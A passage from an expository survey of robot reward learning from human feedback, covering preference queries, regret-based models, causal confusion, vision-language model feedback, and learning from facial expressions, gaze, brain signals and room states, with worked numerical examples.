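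The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. Suppose a question must yield at least 0.3 bits to justify the person's time. The robot asks "Q or R?" once. After the answer, it is 88% sure of one hypothesis, and asking again would yield only 0.214 bits, so it stops. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal if the model of the person is right. They also claimed that choosing one question at a time comes close to the best sequence of questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later paper from the same group, says that information gain has no such guarantee, because the mathematical property the guarantee relies on does not hold when each question depends on earlier answers.

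People can also find two options equally good. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer, with a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

R is the reward of a trajectory. For "Q or P?" with δ = 1, someone who cares only about the laptop answers "about equal" with probability 0.462, and someone who cares about height with probability 0.222. That answer lowers the probability of "height matters" to 0.324. The extra option also makes a choice between the paths more informative. Picking Q now raises the probability to 0.731 instead of 0.638, because an indifferent person would often have answered "about equal".

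To compare the two criteria, Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people about a real robot arm. For each task, participants answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each criterion. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks, and reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs among them in the two simulated tasks. After each simulated task, they also significantly preferred the trajectory learned from the information-gain questions. The researchers left the real arm out of this last test because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long.

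The researchers had participants first rank the features by importance so that their answers would be consistent. Ordinary users may answer less consistently. Participants weren't offered the "about equal" option, which only simulated people used, so the study doesn't show when real people would choose it.

Easy questions don't solve every problem for users. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports an earlier experiment in which several of the 15 participants complained that the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question. The paper also cites a 2021 finding by Habibian and colleagues that easy questions can make people think the robot hasn't learned something when it has. Some designers may not need an accurate reward function. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes a criterion for finding the best behaviour directly.

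### Totals and mistakes

Many systems show people short clips of a trajectory instead of the whole thing. The usual model assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best available behaviour. They call this departure the clip's regret. If chance plays no part in the task, it is

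regret = V*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the most reward that the robot could still collect from that point. The regret-based model puts the negative of this number into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the total.

Suppose a robot loses one unit of reward with every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows three steps towards the goal and another shows three steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will split 50/50 between them. Under the regret-based model, each step away adds two units of regret, one for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. The first clip therefore has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 6. With β = 1, the probability that someone prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−6)), or 99.8%.

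The two models give the same result for the mug, because its four paths are complete and all have the same start. They give different results when a clip ends before showing the consequences of what happens in it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a wall, in a clip that ends just before the crash. Another clip shows a car escaping from the same danger with a scrape. The scrape gives the second clip the lower total, but most people would presumably prefer that clip.

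The summed-reward model can also leave the robot unable to learn what to do, even from unlimited answers. If we add 2 to the reward for every step in the goal example, each step earns +1 instead of −1. Clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so the model predicts the same answers as before. But a robot that earns +1 for every step does best if it never reaches the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret-based model, given unlimited answers about all pairs of clips, identifies a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

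They then tested both models on people recruited online, who learned the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. In the game, each move cost money, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep lost 50. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. They scored each model by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer.

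| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability for the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret-based model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret-based model more often led to near-optimal behaviour. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The summed-reward model achieved this only with a second batch of answers, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, it led to behaviour worse than moving at random.

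If people judge clips by regret but the robot assumes they add up rewards, the robot learns the wrong quantity. In the goal example, it would learn that a step towards the goal is worth 0 and a step away is worth −2. These numbers measure how good each action is compared with the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a robot treats such numbers as rewards. In the goal example, they lead to the right behaviour, but if someone moves the goal, some of the steps the robot learned to avoid become the right ones.

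### Training people to answer as the model assumes

Designers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in similar grid games. They displayed each clip's total reward or regret on the screen, taught people to calculate one of these numbers, or changed only the wording of the question. For the wording change, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to add up rewards, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to think about regret.

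| Method | Target model | People in the group | Did answers fit the model better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Summed reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
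| Training, new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Summed reward | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the numbers worked best, but it requires a reward function, which a real robot would not yet have. Training is more practical, though it may be tiring. People who had learned to calculate regret in one game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards, and they did not apply regret significantly more in a second game. In that second game, the regret-based model also fitted untrained people's answers better than the summed-reward model fitted trained people's answers.

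The groups were small, and the last column of the table comes from comparing performance curves by eye. One row is puzzling because the learned reward improved in the new game even though the answers had not moved towards the regret-based model.

This approach changes the person to suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. Their experiments cannot test this, because the researchers gave everyone the same reward function and taught them its values. Someone deciding how a robot should carry coffee past their face has no such list of values, and practice at adding up totals could change what they pay attention to. The paper cites evidence that people sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their answers will shape a learning system.

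People taught to add up rewards answered more as the algorithm assumed, yet the robot learned a worse reward function from them. The researchers attribute this to the summed-reward model, which cannot distinguish some reward functions from one another. Rewording the question is less intrusive than training people. When asked "Which path do you prefer?", people have to decide whether to judge the outcome or the decision. A clearer question at least lets the robot identify which they were judging.

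### Rewards that fit for the wrong reason

A reward function can predict people's answers and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose that every low path the robot shows is also slow. If someone keeps choosing the low path, a preference for slowness would explain their answers equally well. A robot that learns to value slowness may later carry the mug high and barely move it. Researchers call this causal confusion, because the robot rewards a feature that only correlates with the one that caused the person's choice.

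Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A program used the true reward function to answer 52,326 comparisons for each task. The researchers trained a neural network on the answers, tested it on new comparisons, and then trained each robot to maximize the network's reward.

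| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front. In that region, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrink together, and the network learned to reward decreases in the signed difference. A signed difference can keep falling after it reaches zero, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This behaviour scored an average of 277 under the learned reward function, compared with 124 for a robot trained on the true reward.

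The scratching robot made a similar mistake about position. It also learned to assign reward to the movement of two joints, so it turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because fast movement occurred slightly more often with high reward in the training data.

The failures have the same cause. The network was accurate about behaviour similar to the examples it had seen, but a robot that searches for the highest reward soon starts behaving in ways unlike those examples. The number of comparisons also overstates how much behaviour the data covered. It equals the number of possible pairs among just 324 trajectories, so the same trajectories probably appeared repeatedly.

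Removing irrelevant features from the network's input greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the spoon's position was relevant but the network had learned to use it wrongly. In the scratching task, more comparisons and larger networks did not solve the problem. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

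Another remedy is to ask people why they made each choice. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu (2019) followed each comparison with a question about which feature had mattered most. In simulations, the robot learned faster than from comparisons alone, even when people's answers about features were noisy. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to neural networks, with people giving a reason for each choice. This significantly reduced causal confusion compared with earlier methods, and the robot could reuse a reason from one task in another. In the mug example, "Q, because it stays low" would rule out slowness as the explanation. Asking for reasons works only if people know their reasons and can put them into words.

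### Careless, changeable and cautious answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make mistakes mostly when the options are close in reward, but inattentive people can also make them when the difference is obvious. Suppose someone who cares about height would prefer one path by ten units of reward, and someone who cares about the laptop would prefer the other by the same amount. With β = 1, a single careless click multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis by about 22,000. If the robot's model includes a 10% chance that the person presses the wrong button, the same click multiplies them by only about nine.

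Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect answers. Some simulated people chose with the randomness that β = 1 implies, and some gave slightly less weight to the earlier part of a trajectory. Others skipped a question when both options were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Robots trained on these answers behaved much worse, although the learned reward functions still predicted new answers well. With random choices or skipped questions, the predictions were at least as accurate as with perfect answers. One reward function that was right 99.5% of the time led to worse behaviour than another that was right 98.5% of the time. A designer who checks only whether a reward function predicts people's answers could therefore fail to notice that the robot will behave worse.

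A robot that assumes a single fixed reward function treats contradictory answers as noise, even when the person has sincerely changed their mind. In an example from Basu, someone first wants their self-driving car to let another car merge, but then the other driver frustrates them and they want to overtake. In the mug example, choosing Q over R and later R over Q returns the robot's belief to exactly 0.5, as if the person had never answered. Basu links several comparisons into one longer question so that the robot can learn both preferences and what makes the person switch between them.

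Risk causes a different problem because a clip shows only one possible outcome. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 units. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. But a perfectly reliable person who judges clips by their outcomes will rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss third, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the robot can't learn from their answers whether to gamble. Someone who judges the decision would prefer both gambling clips to the safe one if the prize were 11, even the one that ends in a loss.

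The regret-based model solves this problem only for people who compare average outcomes. Suppose a person chooses a detour over a path with a 5% chance of spilling coffee on the laptop. If the robot assumes that they weigh risks by averages, it concludes that they consider a spill at least 20 times as bad as the detour. Perhaps they consider it only 15 times as bad but dislike taking risks. The robot would then put more effort into preventing an otherwise certain spill than they would want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state that the models they compare do not account for risk aversion.

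Simulated people hide most of these problems. When Bıyık and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions in simulation, the simulated people answered according to the same formula the robot used to interpret their answers, so the robot's model of the person was correct by design. Tien and colleagues could add only errors they had thought of, and they tested each kind separately. Simulation does support their main result in one way, because the answers in the first experiments were perfect and human error therefore can't explain why the robots failed.

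### When a model answers the questions

Recent systems replace the person with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses Google's Gemini to compare pairs of clips and trains the robot's policy directly on Gemini's answers. The researchers expected some wrong answers because such models hallucinate, so they adjusted the training to tolerate them. They tested the method on four simulated tasks and a real robot arm. The training method comes from the regret-based model of preferences. The evidence that the regret-based model fits better came from people, and Gemini may not choose in the same way.

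Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that these models also often decline to answer when a comparison is visually difficult, and that each question takes substantial computing. Their method, *SPEAR*, therefore asks only about pairs that are informative and easy to tell apart, much as Bıyık and colleagues did for people. It reached an average success rate of 88.9% on a set of manipulation tasks, 23.3 percentage points above the methods it was compared with. It also learned three tasks entirely on a real two-armed robot.

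A robot trained this way learns the model's interpretation of the task. That may be enough for an instruction like "open the door", where most people would agree on what counts as success. It isn't enough for the mug, because all four paths bring the coffee to the table. Unless the instructions mention height or the laptop, a vision-language model has no information about which one this person cares about. It may choose R over Q every time because spilling coffee on a laptop is generally bad. The robot would then become almost certain that the laptop matters to someone who cares only about height, and it would make the same mistake with every such user. Success rates would not reveal the error, since they measure whether the robot completed the task, not whether it did so the way the person wanted.

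*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) describes a system in which a small model answers most of the questions and passes the uncertain ones to a human or a larger model. If a human answers them, some of that person's own preferences can reach the robot. But if the small model chose R with high confidence, the question about the mug would never reach a person.

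## Learning from implicit feedback

People react to robots even when no one has asked for feedback. Someone who sees a robot carrying a mug over their laptop may wince or stare at the screen. The reaction takes no effort because they aren't trying to teach the robot, but the robot has to work out what they reacted to.

| Source | What the robot measures | How this becomes a reward estimate | What must be true of the person |
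|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Facial movements, tone of voice or brain activity | A trained model estimates how likely it is that the robot just did something good or bad | They noticed what the robot did, and it caused the reaction |
| Attention | Where they look and for how long | Features of the things they look at become more likely to matter | They look at what they care about, not just at whatever moves |
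| Traces | The state of a room | Objectives that would have led people to leave the room that way become more likely | They could have left it in another state |

The behaviour models used in this work come from research on deliberate ratings, where the person intends to teach and the robot does not have to interpret their expression.

### The same step, praised and scolded

Knox and Stone based TAMER, their 2009 method, on clicker training for animals. A person watches the robot and presses buttons to praise or criticise it. TAMER treats each rating as the value of what the robot has just done in that situation. It learns to predict the ratings, and the robot takes the action with the highest predicted rating. If the robot makes many decisions a second, TAMER divides each rating among the recent decisions.

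Treating people's ratings as a reward signal assumes that the same action in the same situation always earns the same rating. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption with people recruited online in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, they rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that included treats, scolding and a mild electric shock.

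The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds it behaved differently for each group of participants. In the third round it took a safe but slow detour for everyone, so all participants rated the same first step.

| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
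| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Tiredness could explain that decline, but not why one group praised a step that the other two criticised at the same point in training.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a rating measures an action's advantage:

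advantage = value of the action − average value of what the robot currently does.

Suppose a robot carries the mug low on 10% of its trips, for someone who loses two units of reward whenever it goes high. The average reward is −1.8 and a low trip is worth 0, so a low trip has an advantage of 1.8. Once the robot goes low on 90% of its trips, the average rises to −0.2 and the advantage of a low trip falls to 0.2. If the person's praise tracks the advantage, it shrinks toward zero as the robot becomes more reliable.

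This is a problem for a robot that treats ratings as fixed values. Suppose it also tried a medium height early on, which has a penalty of one unit for the person and so had an advantage of 0.8. As low trips keep getting ratings of 0.2, the robot lowers its estimate of the value of low trips until the medium height looks better.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a real wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder and to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards for staying still. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the total of the earlier rapid rewards, so it lowered the predicted rating for staying still.

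Their own method, COACH, uses the rating to adjust the robot's policy directly:

change in w = α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s).

Here w stands for the policy's parameters, f is the rating, α is the learning rate, and π(a | s) is the probability that the robot takes action a in situation s. The gradient ∇π is the direction in which w has to change to make the action more likely. Any positive rating, however small, therefore makes the action more likely, and a rating of zero changes nothing. If ratings measure advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. But it doesn't estimate a reward function, so the robot can't use one to plan when the task changes.

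The wheeled robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simplest with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that suit COACH, so the test did not show how well the method works with ordinary users.

The dog experiment also only partly supports the advantage model. When a dog repeats its usual detour, the advantage is zero, yet people who had already watched the detour twice rated it clearly negatively. They may have been comparing it with the best possible route, as in the regret-based model of preferences.

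### From a face to a reward

To learn from facial expressions, a robot needs a model that converts them into numbers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained such a model on the reactions of people who had a financial stake in a simulated taxi. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers knew the value of every event, so they could use these values to label the video of each person's face. Seventeen people watched three rounds each. The researchers told them that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not that a robot might learn from those reactions.

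Software extracts head and facial muscle movements from the video. A neural network then estimates the probability that the latest event was worth +6, −1 or −5. The network receives no information about the game, so it can be used for other tasks.

The robot starts with the six possible ways of assigning the three values to the three objects. Suppose the taxi hits an object and the network gives +6 a probability of 0.5, −1 a probability of 0.3 and −5 a probability of 0.2. The robot multiplies the probability of each assignment by the network's probability for the value that assignment gives the object, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. One reaction changes the probabilities only a little, but the robot can combine many reactions.

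To find out how much information the faces contained, the six researchers first tried to rank the objects themselves, using the videos and a version of the game that hid what each object was. They scored their rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 on average for random guesses. Their mean score was 0.21, and only one of them, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than chance. The network also did significantly better than chance on new recordings of the same 17 people.

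In a live test, the taxi updated its belief from the faces of ten new people as it drove. With nine of them it earned more than a random policy, and with seven it ended up favouring an assignment that leads to the best driving. Two of the six assignments do this, because they give passengers the highest value, so a random guess would pick one of them about a third of the time.

Fourteen of the original participants also watched a real robot arm sort cans from other objects. The network, trained only on the taxi game, used their facial reactions to score eight arm motions. When Cui and colleagues averaged the scores across all the participants, the resulting ranking had a τ of 0.70 with the true ranking. This is encouraging evidence that reactions carry over between tasks, but a home robot would usually have only one or two people's faces to learn from.

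Those participants only watched, whereas people in the two datasets from *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) were busy with a task of their own and also gave explicit ratings. In one dataset, 72 people played a video game with a small humanoid robot as their teammate and rated it by keyboard. In the other, 40 people posed for a robot photographer and later annotated its actions.

People's faces became less expressive over time. In the game, they reacted more the first time the robot came over to help than the sixth. The decline during the photography sessions was statistically significant but very slight, and expressiveness rose during the few actions before each photo. A robot that interprets a calm face as a lukewarm opinion could therefore make the same mistake that TAMER makes when people praise it less over time. Candon and colleagues measured only how much people's faces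 moved, so their study doesn't show whether a robot could predict a person's rating from their face.

### Brain signals that nobody sent to the arm

When people notice an error, their brains produce an involuntary electrical response called an error-related potential, which scalp electrodes can detect within about half a second. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past four obstacles.

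Their decoder was EEGNet, a small neural network that estimates the probability p that a two-second recording contains an error response. They trained it on other people's recordings before using it on each person's. The arm's reward based on this signal was 1 − p, and the researchers compared three ways of rewarding the arm.

| Condition | What the arm was rewarded for | Success rate late in training |
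|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | Completing the task, with a penalty for collisions | 0% |
| Dense reward | The same, plus staying close to an ideal path | 54% |
| Brain signal | The sparse reward, plus 1 − p | 39% |

The researchers describe the last two results as comparable, although they differ by 15 percentage points and success varied widely within each condition.

The researchers replayed recordings from a public dataset, for which they cite Ehrlich and Cheng's *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (2018). The people in that experiment pressed a key to show where a square had appeared on a screen, then watched a humanoid robot turn its head towards the square or away from it. They never saw an arm, a can or an obstacle.

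Kim and colleagues do not describe a rule for matching a recording to what the arm had just done. If the recordings were not matched to movements, the signal contained no information about which movements were wrong. If the researchers matched error recordings to movements that a program had classed as errors, the program determined what counted as an error and the recordings only added noise. Replaying shuffled recordings would have helped distinguish these cases, but the study compared the brain signal only with programmed rewards. In either case, the arm could not have learned how much clearance a particular person likes.

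*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a second study with the same dataset, changed the reward to 0.5 − p, so that the brain signal adds nothing when the decoder favors neither answer. With the sparse reward alone, the arm succeeded 22% of the time. Adding the brain signal with a weight of 0.3 raised this to 37%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 14%. In the first study, the highest of the three weights tested, 0.7, worked best. A designer therefore can't take a suitable weight from either study, and too high a weight can be worse than not using the signal.

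The choice of dataset matters because decoders transfer poorly. Ehrlich and Cheng decoded reactions to the robot's head with an average accuracy of 69% across 11 people, using a decoder fitted to each person. In an otherwise identical task with a moving cursor, accuracy was 91%. When they trained the decoder on the cursor and tested it on the robot, accuracy was still 68%, but it detected only 35% of the robot's errors. A decoder that never reported an error would have been right about 67% of the time. They advise against reusing a decoder for a new task without recalibrating it.

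Other studies have used live reactions. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues detected errors with 91% balanced accuracy as seven people watched a simulated robot learn to respond to gestures. They then tried the method on a real robot.

*Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021) is the closest live study to the mug example. Thirteen people used a joystick to start a real arm, which then steered itself around obstacles such as a wine glass. They released the joystick if they expected a collision. The researchers used these releases to train a decoder for each person that detected error responses in their brain signals. They weighted each of the arm's trajectories by one minus the probability of an error response, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how far from the obstacle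 the person wanted the arm to stay. The arm adapted after fewer than five trajectories. This is much better evidence that brain signals can reveal a preference, though people first had to give deliberate feedback to train the decoder.

The decoder was right about 70% of the time while the arm was moving. Whether that is enough depends on how often the robot makes mistakes, because the decoder's error reports become less reliable as the robot improves. If a decoder is right 70% of the time both when there is an error and when there isn't, and 30% of the robot's movements are errors, half of the errors it reports are real. If only 5% of the movements are errors, 11% of the reported errors are real. In most of the 13 studies covered by *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026), researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes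 in 20–35% of trials. All the studies took place in laboratories, and average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87%.

### Where the person looks

A person's gaze can help a robot learn which features matter to them. Suppose that as the arm carries the mug along P, someone who cares about the laptop directs 60% of their glances at it, while someone who cares only about height directs 30% there. With equal priors, one glance at the laptop raises the probability that the laptop matters from 0.5 to 0.667, and three independent glances raise it to 0.889. As with silence, the robot must not count the same evidence repeatedly, so it should treat a long look as one glance, however many video frames it fills.

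The calculation fails if the person looks at the laptop because an email has arrived, since they would look whatever they wanted from the robot. Gaze also doesn't show whether the person wants the mug kept away from the laptop or put down next to it, so the robot needs other evidence to decide whether the weight should be positive or negative.

The REACT datasets include gaze direction, but the published analysis does not use it, and Cui and colleagues left gaze for future work. A robot that can see a person's eyes could also use gaze more simply, to check whether the person is watching at all. This would help in the stop-button example, where the robot could learn much less from silence if the person might have been looking at their phone.

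### A carpet nobody has walked on

By the time a robot arrives in a home, the people who live there have already arranged it to suit themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this observation into a method of inverse reinforcement learning that needs no demonstration. The robot considers the histories that could have led to the room it sees, and adds up how likely each one would have been if people had the weights θ:

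P(room | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), summed over every history that ends in that room.

It uses the Boltzmann model for the choices within each history and Bayes' rule to turn the result into a belief about θ.

Jeon and colleagues give the example of a pristine carpet. Suppose that walking around it takes two units of effort, and that crossing it is as bad as four units of effort to someone who wants to protect it. With β = 1, a person who cares about the carpet walks around it with probability 0.881, and a person who doesn't care does so with probability 0.119. If the robot knows that someone has made the trip once, an unmarked carpet raises the probability that they care from 0.5 to 0.881. If they have made it twice, the probability rises to 0.982.

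The robot saw none of these trips, so it has to assume how many there were and what the room was like before them. If there is an even chance that someone laid the carpet after both trips, the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.636. If the family vacuums every morning, footprints disappear whether or not anyone cares about them. The robot also needs to know which histories were possible. A vase on a high shelf could be intact because people value it or because nobody went near it.

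An advantage of traces over reactions is that people who left traces before the robot arrived can't have been performing for it. But traces, like people's own driving, may not show what people want from a robot. A family may avoid the carpet because their shoes are muddy, but not mind a robot with clean wheels crossing it.

### Reacting to something else

A robot that learns from people's reactions usually assumes that it caused them. But Achanccaray and colleagues explain that people also produce error-related potentials when they notice their own mistakes. Ehrlich and Cheng knew which key was right, so they could discard trials in which participants pressed the wrong one. A robot in a kitchen can't tell so easily whether someone is reacting to how it tilted a mug or to realising that they forgot to buy milk. Cui and colleagues avoided the problem by having participants watch in an isolated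 room.

The robot also has to identify which moment a reaction refers to. People usually give deliberate ratings about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, but the timing of facial reactions varies much more. In the taxi experiment, facial reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, because people also react to what they expect. That 6.4-second window would cover more than 40% of the 15-second arm motion in the 2017 study of pushes, and a wince could refer to almost anything the arm did in that time. In the wine-glass study, the decoder was right 83% of the time when the researchers aligned the brain recordings with the moment people released the joystick, compared with 70% when it had to monitor the recordings continuously.

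Smiles were common in the taxi experiment but not strongly associated with good or bad events, though several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval. Frowns and nods were more informative. Brain signals vary between people. With decoders fitted to each person, Ehrlich and Cheng achieved more than 75% accuracy for four participants and less than 65% for three, one of whom was close to chance. Cui and colleagues expect that one model of facial reactions will be useful for most people but that models fitted to individuals will work better. Their participants were mostly computer science students with an average age of 20, so the live test with new people provides little evidence of how well the model would work on older people's faces, for example.

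Finally, the person has to be paying attention. Two of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed found weaker error responses when people were also doing mental arithmetic or became bored. A robot may therefore misinterpret a bored supervisor's weak response as satisfaction.

Recording people's reactions with cameras and electrodes also creates a problem of consent. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without permission, then use the recordings to infer sensitive beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. The researchers obtained their own participants' consent to be recorded and debriefed them afterwards. Participants in Candon and colleagues' video-game dataset agreed to share their data, which includes images of their faces.

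Asking for informed consent can change the feedback. Cui and colleagues kept their explanation vague so that participants would not try to influence the taxi. Someone who knows that a robot learns from their face can exaggerate a frown to get their way. The researchers point out that this could harm others in a place such as a busy hospital. Designers therefore can't assume that reactions are unintentional when users know what the robot records.

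## Missing features and false beliefs in any kind of feedback

A designer can avoid some errors by switching to another kind of feedback. A preference query, for example, shows people their options, so the robot doesn't have to infer what those were. But with any kind of feedback, the person may care about something the robot has no feature for, or may be wrong about what the robot's motion will do.

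### A reason the robot cannot represent

Suppose path P carries the mug past the person's face, so they push the arm down and away from themselves. The robot's model includes only height and the laptop. Because the push lowered the mug, the robot raises the weight on height and carries the mug low from then on. That works until the person lies down on a sofa beside the table, where the low path passes their face. Questions or demonstrations would not have prevented this, since the robot would still have explained the person's behaviour by height or the laptop.

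One response is to give the robot a larger set of possible objectives. But Bobu and colleagues point out that even a complex model may leave something out, and that a robot that keeps expanding its model may fit the latest feedback too closely. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* found that larger models can make learned rewards less robust.

In 2018, Bobu and colleagues proposed that a robot should estimate how well any objective it knows explains a push, and learn less when none explains it well. In 2020 they extended the idea to demonstrations. Designers usually fix the rationality coefficient β in advance, but here the robot infers it together with the weights:

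P(θ, β | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) × P(θ, β).

If some set of weights makes the demonstration look nearly optimal, high values of β become likely. If the demonstration looks poor under every set of weights, only values of β near zero fit, and the robot learns almost nothing about the weights. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. They fix the overall size of θ so that values of β can be compared.

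In the mug example, suppose the person sits in a different place each day and demonstrates whichever path stays furthest from their face. That path is Q on two days and R on the third. A robot that fixes β at 1 becomes 88% sure that height matters. If the robot starts out treating β = 0 and β = 1 as equally likely, it ends up 70% sure that β is 0 and only 61% sure that height matters. The person has been consistent, so the low β means only that height and the laptop don't explain their choices.

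When the robot's confidence is low, what it should do depends on the setting. If it shares a task with someone, it can stop and ask. If it gets a push it can't explain, it can ignore the push and carry on. It can also keep planning with its full belief distribution, which then stays close to the prior.

The method fails if the missing feature always coincides with a known one. If the person sits in the same chair every day and demonstrates Q five times, the same robot becomes 95% sure that height matters.

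### Confidence with real demonstrations and pushes

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

| What people demonstrated | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
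|---|---|---|
| Keeping the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keeping the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High confidence in "avoid the laptop" when the path also happened to avoid it, and low confidence otherwise |
| Keeping the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 together |

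The third row shows the mug problem on a real robot arm. People were trying to keep coffee off their clothes, but the robot inferred that some of them were protecting the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations reduced its confidence in that explanation, because some people had ignored the laptop.

The last row shows the opposite error. The best path under the robot's feature drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot therefore explained a natural movement poorly even though it had the right feature. Low confidence can mean either that a feature is missing or that the robot has the wrong model of how people act, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between the two.

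Inferring θ and β together is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections the robot checks how efficient the push was:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose k is 3 and λ is 0.5. If someone pushes the mug one unit down and two units away from their face, the push has a squared size of 5. A push of one unit straight down would have lowered the mug just as much, so β̂ is 3 / (5 − 1), or 0.75. If they had pushed one unit down and slipped 0.1 units to the side, β̂ would have been 300.

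The robot then scales the usual update by p, its estimate of the probability that a known feature explains the push:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α × p × (Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)).

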